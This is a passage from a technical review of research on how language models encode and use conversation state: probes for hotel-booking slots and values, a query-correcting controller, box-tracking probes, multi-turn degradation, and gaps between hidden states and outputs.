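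| Old value rather than new | where the user stated the old one | 86.8–89.8% |
| New value rather than old | where the user stated the new one | 88.5–94.1% |
| Which of the two is current | decision site | 47.7–59.1% |

### Slots are readable before the query, values mostly are not

Just before the model generates its query, a linear probe can usually detect that the conversation is about a hotel and that the user has set a price range and an area. The slot scores are well above the 53.1% that Parthasarathi and colleagues reported for their trained LSTM, although the two studies used different versions of MultiWOZ.

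It is less clear how much the language models add to the words of the conversation. Dokme and Heck compared their slot probe with probes on 32 directions of the same hidden states, chosen in several ways. Directions chosen with the real labels gave F1 scores of 39% to 45%, and those chosen with shuffled labels gave 22% to 30%. None of these controls is a classifier trained only on the text. The closest comparison is T5, a small text model that they trained to write out the complete state and used as a baseline for their correction program. It reached a slot F1 of 84.5%, and it had to get the values right too. Its test turns were easier because each involved only one domain, but the result suggests that a small model trained on the conversation text could recover everything the slot probe does.

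The exact value is much harder to read at the decision site, where accuracy is 67 to 81 points lower than at the mention. Dokme and Heck tested both positions on the same 3,255 examples, so a difference in the examples can't explain the gap. The high score at the mention is expected, since the probe is reading the word "cheap", for example, from the hidden state at "cheap". The low score at the decision site is more informative because it still beats a control at the model's input, where the last word is the same in every conversation and accuracy was about 2% in the four models tested. The decision site therefore contains some information about values, but a linear probe can't recover most of them.

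A probe can read the value once the prompt names the slot. Dokme and Heck added the text "domain: hotel; price range:" to the prompt and trained the same kind of probe on the hidden state at the end of that text. Accuracy rose by 44 to 69 points. In Qwen 7B, it was 82% to 98% for slots with a few possible values, such as price range, but 3% to 36% for names, times and booking numbers. The model seems to retrieve the price range when it is about to write it, and perhaps copies a hotel's name piece by piece while writing it.

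### A probe for the current value

When a user changes a value, for example from "cheap" to "moderate", the old value remains readable where the user stated it, because a transformer can't revise earlier hidden states. The model could still record the replacement at the decision site. Dokme and Heck looked for such a record by training a probe to choose between the two values, and it did little better than guessing. The probe was right 47.7% to 57.6% of the time on 304 changes in SGD, and 51.0% to 59.1% of the time on 960 artificial MultiWOZ conversations. Small non-linear networks, tried on four of the models, did no better.

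The larger models nevertheless often made the right choice. The artificial conversations came in pairs like the two versions of the hotel booking, and a model got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly in both versions. Llama 70B did this in 72.1% of pairs and Qwen 7B in 2.7%.

Scoring by pairs matters here because accuracy on individual conversations could be mistaken for a weak ability to follow changes. Qwen 7B was right in 417 of 960 individual conversations (43.4%), but it got both versions right in only 13 of the 480 pairs. In about 391 pairs it therefore got exactly one version right, as it would if it chose the same price both times and ignored the user's last message.

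Whether the probe is right also barely predicts whether a good model will be right. Llama 70B was right in 86% of the conversations where the probe was right and in 82% of those where the probe was wrong. It evidently finds the current value in some way that the probe can't detect. The information may be spread over several positions, or the model may compute it only while writing the query. Dokme and Heck say their measurements can't distinguish these possibilities.

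### What the query depends on

To test whether the models use earlier mentions of a value, Dokme and Heck blocked all later positions from attending to the words that stated it. They tested values that the user had given at least three turns earlier and the clerk had not repeated. The share of correct values fell from 47.3–60.5% to 20.2–23.9%. Blocking an equally long stretch of other text changed the share by less than one percentage point.

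The slot probe's output stayed the same in more than 98% of cases. With "cheap" blocked, the hidden state at the decision site still indicates that the user has set a price range, but the model can no longer retrieve which one. This is good evidence that the query depends on the original mention for the value.

They also replaced the hidden states at the mention with those from a conversation in which the user had asked for something else. Before the swap, Qwen 7B favoured the original value by odds of about 65 to 1, and afterwards it favoured the substitute by about 80 to 1. Across the eight models, the share of queries with the substitute rose from about 10% to between 57.5% and 67.0%. Inserting random vectors, or the right content in the wrong place, did not reverse the preference. Because the swap took place in an early layer, it resembles changing the word in the input. The result confirms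 that the model uses what the user said at that point, but gives little evidence about the form in which later layers carry it.

The two versions of the booking allow a finer test, because "cheap" is valid in one and outdated in the other. Dokme and Heck measured the model's preference as

$$z = \log P(\text{cheap}) - \log P(\text{moderate})$$

and blocked the word "cheap" in each version. Over 214 such pairs, $z$ fell by an average of 14.66 when the first value still applied and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it. A fall of 6.31 divides the odds of "cheap" over "moderate" by about 550, so the outdated mention still has a considerable effect on the scores.

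With "cheap" blocked, "moderate" is the only price left in either version, so the model probably ends up with a similar preference in both. The fall would then be larger when "cheap" was still valid mostly because the model favoured it more to begin with. A lower score for an outdated value also doesn't mean that the value was ever likely to appear in the query. Dokme and Heck point out that blocking the only mention of a value should reduce its support in both versions, and they don't claim to have found a separate mechanism that tracks validity.

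They then followed real changes in SGD over several turns. At the turn of the change, all eight models depended more on the mention of the new value than on the mention of the old one. Four turns later, the difference had vanished in four models and reversed in the other four. Only the original mentions were blocked, so if the clerk had repeated the new value, a model could still read it there. The reversal therefore doesn't show that these models had gone back to the old value.

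Outdated values can cause wrong queries, though. In simulated bookings, Dokme and Heck took cases where the model had written an outdated value in its query, blocked the mention of that value, and had the model write the query again. This produced the current value in 17 of 29 cases for Qwen 7B and 47 of 121 for Llama 8B, compared with 3 and 8 when they blocked random text. When the original query was correct, blocking the outdated mention almost never did harm.

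Such errors were fairly rare. Qwen 7B wrote only the current value after 692 of 753 changes (92%), and Llama 8B after 702 of 884 (79%). Qwen 7B handles the changes that users typically make, perhaps just by using the most recent mention, which is usually right in an ordinary booking. It scored only 2.7% on the artificial pairs, each of which includes a version where the model has to ignore a proposed change.

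*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that in every one, earlier information disrupted the recall of later information more than the reverse. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that as updates to the same item accumulate, models first return the most recent outdated values, then much older ones, and finally values that never appeared.

### How queries go wrong

Dokme and Heck looked most closely at queries that left out a constraint, such as a hotel search that specified the centre but not a price. They sorted these omissions by the slot probe's estimate of whether the user had constrained the slot, and by how strongly the model favoured the current value over the closest alternative once the query included the slot's name.

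If the probe gave the slot a probability of 30% or less, they classed the omission as missing structure. If the probability was at least 70% but the model ranked a different value higher, they attributed the omission to the value. If both measurements supported the correct constraint and the model still left it out, they called it a failure of deployment, meaning that the information was present but did not reach the query. They classed the remaining cases as unclear.

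They then added only the missing slot's name to the query and let the model fill in the value.

| Type of omission | Qwen 7B: cases | Qwen 7B: repaired | Llama 8B: cases | Llama 8B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing structure | 230 | 47.8% | 152 | 12.5% |
| Wrong value | 38 | 13.2% | 28 | 3.6% |
| Failure to act on it | 197 | 93.4% | 72 | 48.6% |
| Unclear | 222 | 55.4% | 113 | 13.3% |

Naming the slot repaired failures of deployment more often than failures from missing structure, as the classification predicted. The repair rate was 36 to 81 points higher in all six models tested this way. Dokme and Heck acknowledge that the comparison is partly circular, because they had already supplied the slot's name when they measured the preference for a value. A model that passes that test is likely to produce the right value when given the name again.

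Qwen 7B could give the correct value in 47.8% of the missing-structure cases as soon as it was given the slot's name, even though the probe had found little sign of these slots. "Missing" therefore only means missing from what the probe could read at the decision site.

The mix of errors also varies widely between models. Failures of deployment made up 55% of omissions in OLMo 7B and 11% in Mistral 7B, so no single explanation accounts for the omissions in all eight models. Not every model was given every test.

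### Correcting queries with a slot probe

Dokme and Heck built a controller that uses a probe at the decision site to find slots and the conversation text to find their values, since each is easiest to find there. The model writes its query as usual. The controller then proposes to add any missing slot to which the probe gives a probability above 70%, and to delete any included slot with a probability below 50%. For an added slot, it looks up the latest value that the user explicitly stated. It keeps any slot that the user's own words support, and it replaces a value only if the user later stated a different one in a message with a phrase that signals a change.

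If the model searched for a hotel in the centre and left out the price, the controller would add the price range, taking "moderate" from the user's second request. These rules work in the version where the user confirms the change. If the user instead says to ignore the change, the controller would probably still choose "moderate", since that is the last price the user named.

The main test used five of the models and 1,000 simulated bookings per model. A query counted as exact if it matched the reference query completely. The test compared the controller with two other methods. In prompted tracking, the language model first wrote out the whole state itself, with or without worked examples. The second method used the T5 model, trained on the same 22,083 turns as the slot probe. The last row gives the results when the program supplied the correct query.

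| Method | Task success | Exact queries | Correct queries left correct | Wrong queries repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 27.2% | 31.8% | – | – |
| Prompted tracking, no examples | 32.8% | 35.3% | 50.3% | 20.9% |
| Prompted tracking, ten examples | 36.3% | 39.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
| Trained T5 tracker | 37.2% | 54.9% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| Controller | 37.1% | 62.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% |
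| Correct query supplied | 42.3% | 98.3% | – | – |

The controller nearly doubled the share of exact queries and completed tasks as well as the T5 tracker. Its main advantage is that it rarely makes a correct query wrong. It is also faster, adding about 5 to 7 milliseconds per query on the two models that Dokme and Heck timed, compared with roughly 100 for T5 and around a second for prompted tracking.

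Some of the improvement has little to do with conversation state. Deleting slots and values that the database doesn't accept would alone have raised the share of exact queries from 31.8% to 44.5%, about two fifths of the controller's gain. Task success also rose unevenly. OLMo 7B went from 13.0% to 37.6%, while the other four models gained an average of 6.3 percentage points.

There is good evidence that the probe supplies information specific to each conversation. In a replay of earlier queries from Qwen 7B, 70.8% of queries were exact with the controller, compared with 51.8% for the model alone. The controller's figure fell to 58.6% when it used probe scores from other conversations in the same domain, and to 50.1% when simple text rules replaced the probe. The pattern was the same for Llama 8B. As expected, the controller restored constraints the model had failed to act on much more often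 (83.3%) than those for which the model preferred a wrong value (13.1%).

The controller works only when the list of slots is known in advance, labelled conversations are available for training the probe, and each search concerns a single domain. It also ignores everything the clerk says, so when a traveller accepts a moderately priced hotel that the clerk suggested, the controller can't find the new price, which only the clerk mentioned. In conversations written by people, 21% of the values had no support in the user's messages. The controller raised the share of exact queries in these conversations from 16.8% to 32.6%, about half the gain it achieved with simulated users.

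Even with correct queries, only 42.3% of bookings succeeded, so most of the remaining failures must come from other parts of the system, such as the replies the model writes after the search.

### Tracking objects in boxes

Dialogues about bookings give a tester little control over what changes and when. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler task. A text states which objects are in seven numbered boxes, then describes objects being put into boxes, removed or moved between them. It ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to continue. The contents of the boxes are a kind of conversation state, with boxes in place of slots.

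Tang and colleagues tested whether a model updates a record of all the boxes as it reads, or gathers what it needs once the text names a box. They trained probes on the hidden state at the final "the". In CodeLlama 13B, probes trained to identify which box an object was in stayed below 30% accuracy on the objects mentioned in the text, with chance at about 12%. Probes trained only to detect whether the object was in the box named at the end approached 90%, with chance at about 50%. Llama 3.1 70B gave a similar result. The hidden state encoded the contents of the requested box but apparently not those of the other six.

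They also tested whether probes could read a box's contents earlier, at the box's number in each sentence that changed those contents. The other scores suggest that they could not, even though the probes were right 88% of the time.

| Model and position | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B, box number at each change | 88% | 29% | 13% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, box number at each change | 85% | 51% | 15% | 23% |
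| CodeLlama 13B, box number at the end | 77% | 36% | 9% | 14% |
| CodeLlama 13B, final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% | 60% |

Recall is the share of objects actually in the box that the probe placed there. Precision is the share of objects the probe placed in the box that were actually there. F1 is calculated from these two. The first and last rows have almost the same accuracy, although the probe at the final "the" is far better.

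### Why accuracy can hide a poor probe

At any moment, nearly all objects are absent from a given box, so a probe can often be correct by predicting "absent". If the object is in the box for 45 of 1,000 predictions, a probe that always predicts "absent" would be correct on the other 955.

| | Probe says "present" | Probe says "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Object is in the box | 13 | 32 |
| Object is not in the box | 87 | 868 |

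The probe detects 13 of the 45 objects, a recall of 29%. Of its 100 "present" predictions, 13 are correct, a precision of 13%. Its accuracy is still 88%, with 881 of the 1,000 cases classified correctly. Always predicting "absent" would give a higher accuracy, 95.5%, but would detect no objects.

In general, if a share $b$ of the cases is positive, and the probe has recall $R$ and precision $P$, then

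$$1 - \text{accuracy} = b\left[(1 - R) + R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets represents the objects the probe misses, and the second represents its false alarms. Both are multiplied by $b$, so a probe's accuracy rises as positive cases become rarer, even if its recall and precision stay equally poor. With $R = 0.29$ and $P = 0.13$, the bracket is about 2.65, so accuracy is 88% if 4.5% of cases are positive and 97% if 1% are.

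The invented counts reproduce CodeLlama's three percentages, but they can't be its real counts. Tang and colleagues calculated accuracy only for objects mentioned in the text, but they apparently calculated recall and precision for all 100 possible objects. A box never held more than three objects, so at most 3% of those cases were positive.

A precision of 13% is thus at least four times what random guessing would achieve, so the probe did pick up some information about the box. Tang and colleagues also gave positive cases more weight in training because they were scarce, which pushes a probe towards answering "present" and encourages false alarms. That makes the low precision less damning, but it makes the low recall more damning, because the probe still missed most of the objects.

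Slots have the same imbalance. If a user has constrained four of MultiWOZ's 35 slots, a probe that marks every slot as inactive is 89% accurate but has an F1 of 0. Dokme and Heck's slot scores of 75% to 81% are F1 scores, so marking every slot as inactive can't produce them.

### Removed objects

Tang and colleagues also examined how a model stops listing an object after it is removed from a box. They found a signal at the object's name that made the model less likely to mention the object later. This "remove tag" applied to the object, not to a particular box. That made no difference in their original data because each object was in only one box.

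The tag matters when the text says to remove a hat from Box 0 although the hat is in Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of these tests, and Llama 70B did so in 49%. When an object was removed and later put into another box, CodeLlama left it out in 62% of tests and Llama 70B in only 1%. Erasing the tag from the hidden state made the model include the hat again in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama 70B's, so the tag was one cause of the error.

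### Do the two studies agree?

Before a model needs a detail, probes have trouble finding its exact value in the hidden state at the last position. The value becomes much easier to read once the text names the slot or box it belongs to. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reports a mechanism that fits this pattern. In Gemma and Llama models, it traces a small group of attention heads that passes on updated links between objects and their properties, and uses them when the text contains a question about the object.

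Dokme and Heck's readable slots, which amount to a summary of the conversation before the query, seem compatible with Tang and colleagues' results. Tang and colleagues' probes also found a summary of sorts, since at the final "the" they identified with high accuracy which objects the text had mentioned. Encoding that the user has said something about the price is similar to encoding that the text has mentioned a hat. Neither requires the model to work out the current price or which box the hat is in now.

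Dokme and Heck's larger models often chose the current value correctly, so they are a stronger test of how a capable model works than the models Tang and colleagues used. Tang and colleagues used models without instruction tuning and mostly gave them just the text to continue, with no instructions or worked examples. With that kind of prompt, CodeLlama listed the full contents of a box correctly in fewer than 30% of tests. A model that mostly fails at a task may lack a running record simply because it is bad at the task. Llama 70B did better, but with the same kind of prompt it was still right only 26% to 56% of the time, depending on how often the box's contents had changed.

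Both studies also rely on simple probes, and the choice of probe can greatly affect the result. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) used short stories in which people carry objects from room to room, and tried to read each object's location from the hidden state of Qwen2.5 7B at the end of every sentence. A linear probe was right 42.0% of the time, while a more elaborate decoder reached 98.1% on the same hidden states.

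But that decoder does much of the tracking itself. It estimates where each person is and who holds each object, detects whether each sentence changes anything, and carries everything else forward. A fixed rule then gives each held object the location of the person holding it. Without the part that carries information forward, the same approach reached only 46.2%. Liu's result shows that the hidden state after "Mary went to the garden" contains the event, but not that the model has inferred that the football Mary is holding is now in the garden too. The result is compatible with Tang and colleagues' conclusion, but it rules out the stronger claim that the intermediate hidden states lack the information needed for tracking.

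The near-chance results for the current value may hold only at the decision site. In *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the user changes a preference several times and then asks for the latest one by name. Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final layer at the position where the answer begins. Even when the model gave an outdated answer, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen 7B and 82.2% in Llama 8B. With shuffled labels, the probability was 3% to 6%.

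The contrast is most likely due to the probes' positions, because the question had already named the preference, just as the slot's name made values readable for Dokme and Heck. The probes also had different tasks. Guo and colleagues' probe chose from a fixed list of 21 values, while Dokme and Heck tested theirs on pairs of values and wordings that were not in its training data. Running both probes at both positions in the same conversations would show whether position explains the contrast, but nobody has done this yet.

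### Newer models

The eight models in Dokme and Heck's study are well behind the best models of late 2026, whose developers don't give outside researchers access to the hidden states. The behaviour of these newer models suggests that simple changes of value are now a minor problem. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turned single questions into conversations in which the user reveals details gradually, revises them or switches to a related task. With two revised details, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 97.0% on maths problems and from 80% to 77% on database queries, the task most like a hotel search. Switching tasks twice lowered these scores to 87.5% and 65%. When a conversation combined two of each kind of change, accuracy on the maths problems was 80.5%.

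Long chains of changes are still difficult to track. Guo and colleagues gave two frontier models logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software builds between slots, and asked what a slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state directly.

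## Why replies miss context that the model has encoded

A model can fail to use context in its reply even when a probe easily reads that context from its hidden states. Piccini and Spanakis's HRED grouped conversations by topic, yet volunteers rated most of its replies as wrong. There are four main explanations for such failures. Training may reward vague replies that suit almost any conversation. The decoder may be too weak to use the context vector. The vector may contain little more than traces of topic words. Or the vector may hold the relevant information, but the model selects the wrong part or fails to use it. More than one explanation can apply to the same model.

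### Vague replies are often the most probable ones

Li, Galley and colleagues blamed how models are trained and how they choose replies. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), they asked a model trained on film subtitles, "How old are you?" The top-ranked reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79. "Twenty-five" ranked much lower, at −1.64. "I don't know" appears in 0.45% of the subtitle sentences, which is a lot for one phrase, while each specific answer is rare.

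Replies can miss context that the model has encoded even if the model learns its data perfectly. Suppose 10% of people who are asked where to eat say "I don't know", and the other 90% name one of 100 restaurants, each equally often. Each restaurant then has a probability of 0.9%, so "I don't know" is the most probable reply. A model that samples replies according to these probabilities would still name a restaurant nine times out of ten. Serban and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their HRED, whose most probable replies were mostly generic, while random samples often stayed on topic.

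Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply $T$ that has the most mutual information with the message $S$, which means the reply that the message makes much more probable than it would otherwise be:

$$\log \frac{p(S,T)}{p(S)\,p(T)} = \log p(T \mid S) - \log p(T)$$

They added a weight $\lambda$ to control how heavily common replies are penalised:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \left\{\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)\right\}$$

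For example, suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.01 after a certain question and 0.008 in general, while the name of a hotel has a probability of 0.004 after the question and 0.00001 in general. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "I don't know" scores −2.2 and the hotel scores 0.2, so the hotel wins although it is less probable. Bayes' rule turns the same objective into a second form, leaving out a term that is the same for every reply:

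$$\hat{T} = \arg\max_T \left\{(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T)\right\}$$

The last term measures how well the reply predicts the message. "I don't know" could answer almost any question, so it predicts none of them well.

The first form also penalises fluent sentences and can produce ungrammatical ones, so Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first few words. The second form requires a complete reply, so they generated many candidate replies and reranked them with another network trained to predict messages from replies. The table shows their results on Twitter conversations. The last two columns show the number of distinct words, and of distinct pairs of neighbouring words, each divided by the total number of words generated.

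| How the program chooses a reply | BLEU | Different words | Different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reply | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Penalty for common replies | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Reply should also predict the message | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |

Li and colleagues trained the main model in the usual way and changed only how the program chose a reply. If the model had ignored the message, $p(T \mid S)$ would equal $p(T)$, and for any $\lambda$ below 1 the first formula would rank the replies as before. The higher BLEU score therefore suggests that the model's probabilities already contained information about the message that the usual way of choosing a reply did not use. The argument is not exact, because the program also adjusted for length and penalised only the first words. The second method also benefits from its extra network. The Twitter inputs included only one turn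 before the message, so the result provides little evidence about longer conversations.

This explanation fits the plain chatbot in Piccini and Spanakis's study better than the HRED, because the plain chatbot's replies were vague but often acceptable, while the HRED's were often wrong or ungrammatical. Neither chatbot computed word probabilities, so the argument about likelihood applies to them only loosely.

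### A decoder that can't make use of the vector

In a basic encoder-decoder, the context vector sets only the decoder's initial hidden state. Each word the decoder writes updates that state, so the context's influence fades as the reply gets longer. Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, argued that errors can then build up, because one poor word affects all the words after it. They plotted word probabilities for only one input, which is thin evidence, and found that the model's confidence tended to grow along the reply while the words got worse. The model began to repeat itself without attention, and it still produced an irrelevant word near the end when attention was added. They suggested penalising overconfidence during training but did not test this.

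The HRED's reply about "anything good German" has the right subject but makes no sense, which a weak decoder would explain well. Most of the model's other replies were ungrammatical too. However, its three networks were trained together, so the study can't distinguish a poor decoder from a poor context vector.

To check whether the decoder is at fault, a tester could freeze the encoder and the context network, then train the decoder for longer. The context vectors stay the same, so if the replies improve, the old decoder was at fault. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a related test on language models. It takes the final hidden state from one stage of training and converts it into word scores with the readout (the last matrix in the model) from another stage. If the other readout gets the answer right more often, the hidden state contained information that its own readout didn't use. A linear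 probe on the same hidden states estimates how much of this information they contain. Swapping readouts tests only the model's last step, so it can't reveal a problem in an earlier layer.

Even after training on millions of subtitle pairs, Serban and colleagues' HRED did no better than a model without a context network. This is only weak evidence against the explanation that decoders get too little training, because a decoder can learn little about using a long conversation from isolated pairs.

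### Too little in the vector to use

If the context vector mostly reflects vocabulary, even an excellent decoder can do little more than choose words that suit the topic. Piccini and Spanakis's HRED did roughly that when it produced "museum" and "hotel" after talk of holidays. Other small models also seem to rely mostly on vocabulary. Averaged word vectors accounted for most of the topic accuracy in Saleh and colleagues' probes, and shuffling the words of the history barely affected the small transformer's predictions.

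The explanation is less convincing for slots. In one of Parthasarathi and colleagues' LSTMs, training made the slots mentioned so far much easier to read, but most of the values remained unreadable. The small models may therefore have encoded that the user had mentioned a price without encoding which price.

For large language models, traces of vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. The two versions of each of Dokme and Heck's paired bookings mention the same prices and differ only in the user's last message, yet Llama 70B usually chose the right price in both.

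### Information that the model fails to apply

The remaining explanation is that the model has the information but applies it badly. In the booking study, some queries left out a constraint even though the probe found the slot and the model favoured the right value. In a different kind of example, *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested whether models use information that their character can't have, such as a remark out of earshot or a private message to someone else. The control scenes were identical except that the character had access to the information.

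Net use was 74.7 percentage points for unheard speech, 72.0 for private messages, 60.6 for hidden actions and 35.6 for speech in a language the character doesn't understand. Models were also asked directly about the character's access. Among replies from models that had answered correctly, net use was still 60.7 points, the same as the average over all four kinds of scene. These models could work out the relevant state when asked, but they didn't apply it in their replies. A forgotten hotel price is the same kind of failure, except that the model uses too little context rather than too much.

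### Requests spread over several turns

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether models can combine details from different turns. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, revealed at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the user had no pieces left.

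When instructions were split across several messages, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model received the original instruction at once, across 15 models and six kinds of task. Putting all the pieces in a single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so splitting the instructions had removed little information. Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating the pieces, with two models and four of the tasks.

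| How the user gives the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, earlier ones repeated every time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful comparison. In both, the last message contains everything the model needs, so difficulty in finding old details can't explain why GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when a conversation came before it. Something in the earlier conversation must have interfered. Repeating the pieces at the end did raise GPT-4o's score by 17.5 points, though some of this gain may come from the extra attempt at an answer.

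Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times and measured aptitude, the 90th-percentile score, and unreliability, the gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. A model that solves a problem in six of ten runs has an average score of 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. Spreading the request over several turns lowered aptitude by only 16% but raised unreliability by 112%. The models could therefore often use the scattered details, but whether they did so varied from run to run, which is hard to explain if the details were never encoded.

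According to Laban and Hayashi, models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too much on their own wrong answers. If they do rely too much on those answers, removing their earlier replies should help considerably. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, however, replacing those replies with "Acknowledged" raised the average score only slightly. That experiment used different models and tasks, but it suggests that earlier replies are only part of the problem.

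The 39% is also out of date for current models, since the newest ones in the study were from early 2025. In Tack and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 lost little accuracy when users revised details, but combining several kinds of change still lowered its scores considerably. Laban and Hayashi did not examine hidden states, so their study can't show directly which details the models had encoded when they failed.

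### When the user changes the subject

Context can also persist for too long. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, joined the openings of unrelated conversations to create sudden changes of topic. At each user turn, they asked ten models whether the user had changed the subject and which earlier turns were still relevant. After a complete change of subject, the correct list of relevant turns is empty. The over-carry rate is the share of topic changes at which the model lists any earlier turn:

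$$OC = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t \in I} \mathbf{1}\{|\hat{G}_t| > 0\}$$

Here $I$ is the set of turns where the topic changes, $\hat{G}_t$ is the model's list at turn $t$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the list is non-empty and 0 otherwise. The table shows results for five of the models on conversations from TopiOCQA (factual questions) and MSC (personal chat). The F1 score measures how well the model detects topic changes.

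| Model | TopiOCQA: F1 | TopiOCQA: over-carry | MSC: F1 | MSC: over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.548 | 0.945 |
| Phi-4 | 0.367 | 0.002 | 0.486 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.612 | 0.446 | 0.812 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.002 | 0.618 | 0.036 |
| o3 | 0.973 | 0.003 | 0.763 | 0.309 |

GPT-4o-mini detected topic changes in personal chat better than any other model, yet it listed earlier turns as relevant at every change. This fits the idea that a model can detect a change without acting on it. Adding a phrase that announced the change lowered o3's over-carry rate on MSC from 0.309 to 0.176, so o3's problem was partly a failure to detect the change.

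A low over-carry rate doesn't always mean good tracking. A model that never lists any earlier turn gets the best possible rate, 0, and Phi-4 had a very low rate on TopiOCQA despite being poor at detecting topic changes. Sinha and colleagues scored the lists, not the models' ordinary replies, and a model might list an old turn but ignore it in its reply. GPT-4o's near-zero rates also show that stale context didn't affect every model, even among older ones.

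### Do hidden states contain more than the output?

Two studies from 2026 report that hidden states contain information that models fail to express. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took multiple-choice questions and averaged the difference between a model's hidden states for correct and incorrect answers. Fifty questions were enough to estimate this direction, $\hat\delta$. They then scored each candidate answer $A$ to a new question $Q$ by how far its hidden state, scaled to length 1, lay along the direction:

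$$s(A) = \hat{\delta} \cdot \tilde{h}(Q, A)$$

For comparison, Armstrong and colleagues also chose the answer whose text had the highest average log-probability. The hidden-state direction did better in all five models, by 10 to 32 percentage points on science questions and by 38 to 52 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They conclude that the hidden states contain more information about which answer is correct than the output reflects.

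An answer's log-probability may understate how well a model would choose if it saw all the options together, so the true gap could be smaller. The direction's advantage also disappeared when a model wrote five answers to each trivia question. Using the direction to choose among them gave 35.3% correct answers, compared with 36.0% when the model picked the most probable word at each step. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the format of the answers, which were longer and more varied than those used to estimate the direction.

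In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap on a different task. They tested whether hidden states encode three things about a request: whether it requires outside information, further processing such as a calculation, or an action such as making a booking. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last position before the reply, using 1,600 requests. They also gave each model the label definitions and four examples, and asked it to classify the requests itself. The table shows how often each method got all three labels right on 920 new requests.

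| Model | Probe | Best text-only classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 86.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 86.0% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 54.4% |

The probes beat the models' own answers by 25 to 38 percentage points. However, a classifier that used only words and letter sequences also beat every model's own answers, by at least 16 points. Much of the gap may therefore come from the 1,600 labelled examples, from which the classifiers learned how to apply the definitions. For instance, a request to find a hotel does not count as an action, even if the user plainly intends to book one. A model given four examples could easily get such cases wrong even if its answers expressed everything it had encoded.

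The better evidence comes from 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests that the model needs live data, but the request itself contains the answer. The probes were right 58% to 62% of the time and the text-only classifiers at most 39%, so the hidden states contained information beyond the vocabulary of the requests. Choo and colleagues don't report the models' own answers to these requests. They acknowledge that they did not test whether models use this information when choosing tools.

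Both studies find that hidden states contain more information than the output, but they measure the output differently, so the sizes of the gaps they report can't be compared. Armstrong and colleagues use the log-probability of each answer's text, while Choo and colleagues use a model's attempt to apply an unfamiliar classification. Either measure could miss information that does reach the output. Neither study used multi-turn conversations.

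Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for the point at which a model loses such information, by also measuring the scores that come between the hidden state and the answer. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from some premises, with half the conclusions valid. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" is its margin:

$$m = u \cdot h, \qquad \text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } m > 0 \\ \text{no} & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

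Here $h$ is the final hidden state and $u$ is the difference between the readout's weights for "yes" and "no". A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, so it was right exactly half the time. Yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, and the margin alone reached 0.887. Valid conclusions usually had higher margins, but all the margins were above 0. Moving the threshold raised accuracy to 81.0%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect (81.9%).

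Most of the information had therefore reached the output scores, but the model lost it when picking a word. As with "I don't know", a general preference for one answer outweighed the evidence from the input. Correcting for that preference recovers information without retraining the model. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe outperformed the margin by only 0.008, so it found almost nothing in the hidden states that was missing from the output scores.

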